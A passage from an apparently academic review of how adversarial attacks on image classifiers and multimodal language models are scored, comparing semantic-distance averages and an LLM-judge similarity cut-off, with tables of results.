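| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

WordNet and CLIP were the best at picking near targets. All three language-based sources were better than WordNet at picking distant ones, plausibly because of WordNet's tied scores for distant classes.

A second test sorts all classes by how similar their weights are to those of the true class, then converts the new label's position into a number between 0 and 1. For the furthest targets, the order was the same as in the first test, but the differences were small. The average was 0.31 with CLIP, 0.30 with BERT and TinyLLAMA, and 0.29 with WordNet.

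Both tests judge a measure of meaning by the behaviour of vision networks, so they have the same circularity as weight similarity. If a network links brain coral with jackfruit, a source that ranks jackfruit as the nearest class to brain coral will score well. CLIP was trained partly on images, so its advantage over the text-only models for near targets may reflect what things look like rather than what their names mean. Comparing the measures with people's judgments of how related the classes are would be a more independent test.

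### When extra mistakes improve the average

The average distance per mistake has the same weakness as the top-k misclassification rate, because it leaves out how many mistakes there are. If a network makes ten mistakes at a hierarchical distance of 5 and then ten more at a distance of 1, the average falls from 5 to 3.

The average distance per error can stay nearly the same even when an attack causes many more errors. PGD raised the error rate of Jeanneret and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 68.6% to 87.7%, but the average distance per error only went from 3.21 to 3.20. Averaging over all images instead, with a distance of zero for correct answers, gives 2.20 before the attack and 2.81 after it, an increase of 27%.

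The same average is a poor guide when comparing ways of training. Jeanneret and colleagues developed a defence in which the network first learns to tell kingdoms apart, then phyla, and so on down to species. They tried two schedules, with these results on unattacked images:

| Schedule | Accuracy | Average distance per error | Average distance per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each level | 26.4% | 2.97 | 2.19 |
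| More time for the lower levels | 34.1% | 2.98 | 1.96 |

The first schedule has a very slightly better average per error, but it makes 12% more errors. The average per image correctly ranks the second schedule higher.

An average per image has its own drawback, because it mixes how often an attack succeeds with how severe its effects are. The thresholded score of Mopuri and colleagues does this, since it counts an unchanged label, which has a Wu–Palmer similarity of 1, as not serious. A low score can mean that an attack produced mostly mild errors or that it rarely worked. Either average therefore needs to be reported with the error rate.

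Adding up distances also gives every step in the tree equal weight. Seven confusions within a genus then count as much as one confusion between a plant and an animal, and few users would accept that weighting in every application. Reporting the share of errors at each distance would let readers apply their own weights.

### Answers in free text

Many current systems don't choose from a fixed list of classes. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes a free-form answer to a question about a photograph. It doesn't rank 1,000 labels, so the experimenter can't look up the top five for the source image and has to compare the answers directly.

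In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with another language model. Their attacks target a second photograph instead of a class. The model under attack describes the altered image and the target photograph, and the judging model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score is above 0.5. The judging model's instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a general theme.

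Nie and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 for two attacks on 19 models. The success rates fell as the cut-off rose, and many were close to zero at the highest cut-offs. The better attack stayed ahead over most of the range. The comparison between attacks is therefore fairly stable, but a success rate means little without the cut-off.

They also publish the average score, which needs no cut-off and can rank models differently from the success rate. One attack succeeded more often against Grok 4.3 than against Qwen 3.5 (79.6% vs. 77.9%), but its average score was lower against Grok 4.3 (0.637 vs. 0.664).

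The scoring is deliberately coarse. The judge has instructions to ignore fine-grained details and concentrate on the main subject, so "a husky in the snow" and "a malamute in the snow" would probably count as nearly the same. That suits an attack meant to replace one scene with another, but it would hide the confusions between breeds or species that make up many ImageNet errors. Extra information also doesn't lower the score much if it doesn't contradict the other description. In one example, the source image shows a toy fire engine and the target shows geese, and one model described a goose in front of a play structure that looks like a fire engine.

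The score also measures closeness to the attacker's target, not distance from the correct answer. Mopuri and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for classifiers, in which a targeted attack would also succeed if it produced a label close to the target. A low score can mean that the model still described the source image correctly or that it described something unrelated to either photograph. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could ask the judge to compare the descriptions of the altered and source images, using instructions that keep the details relevant to the application.
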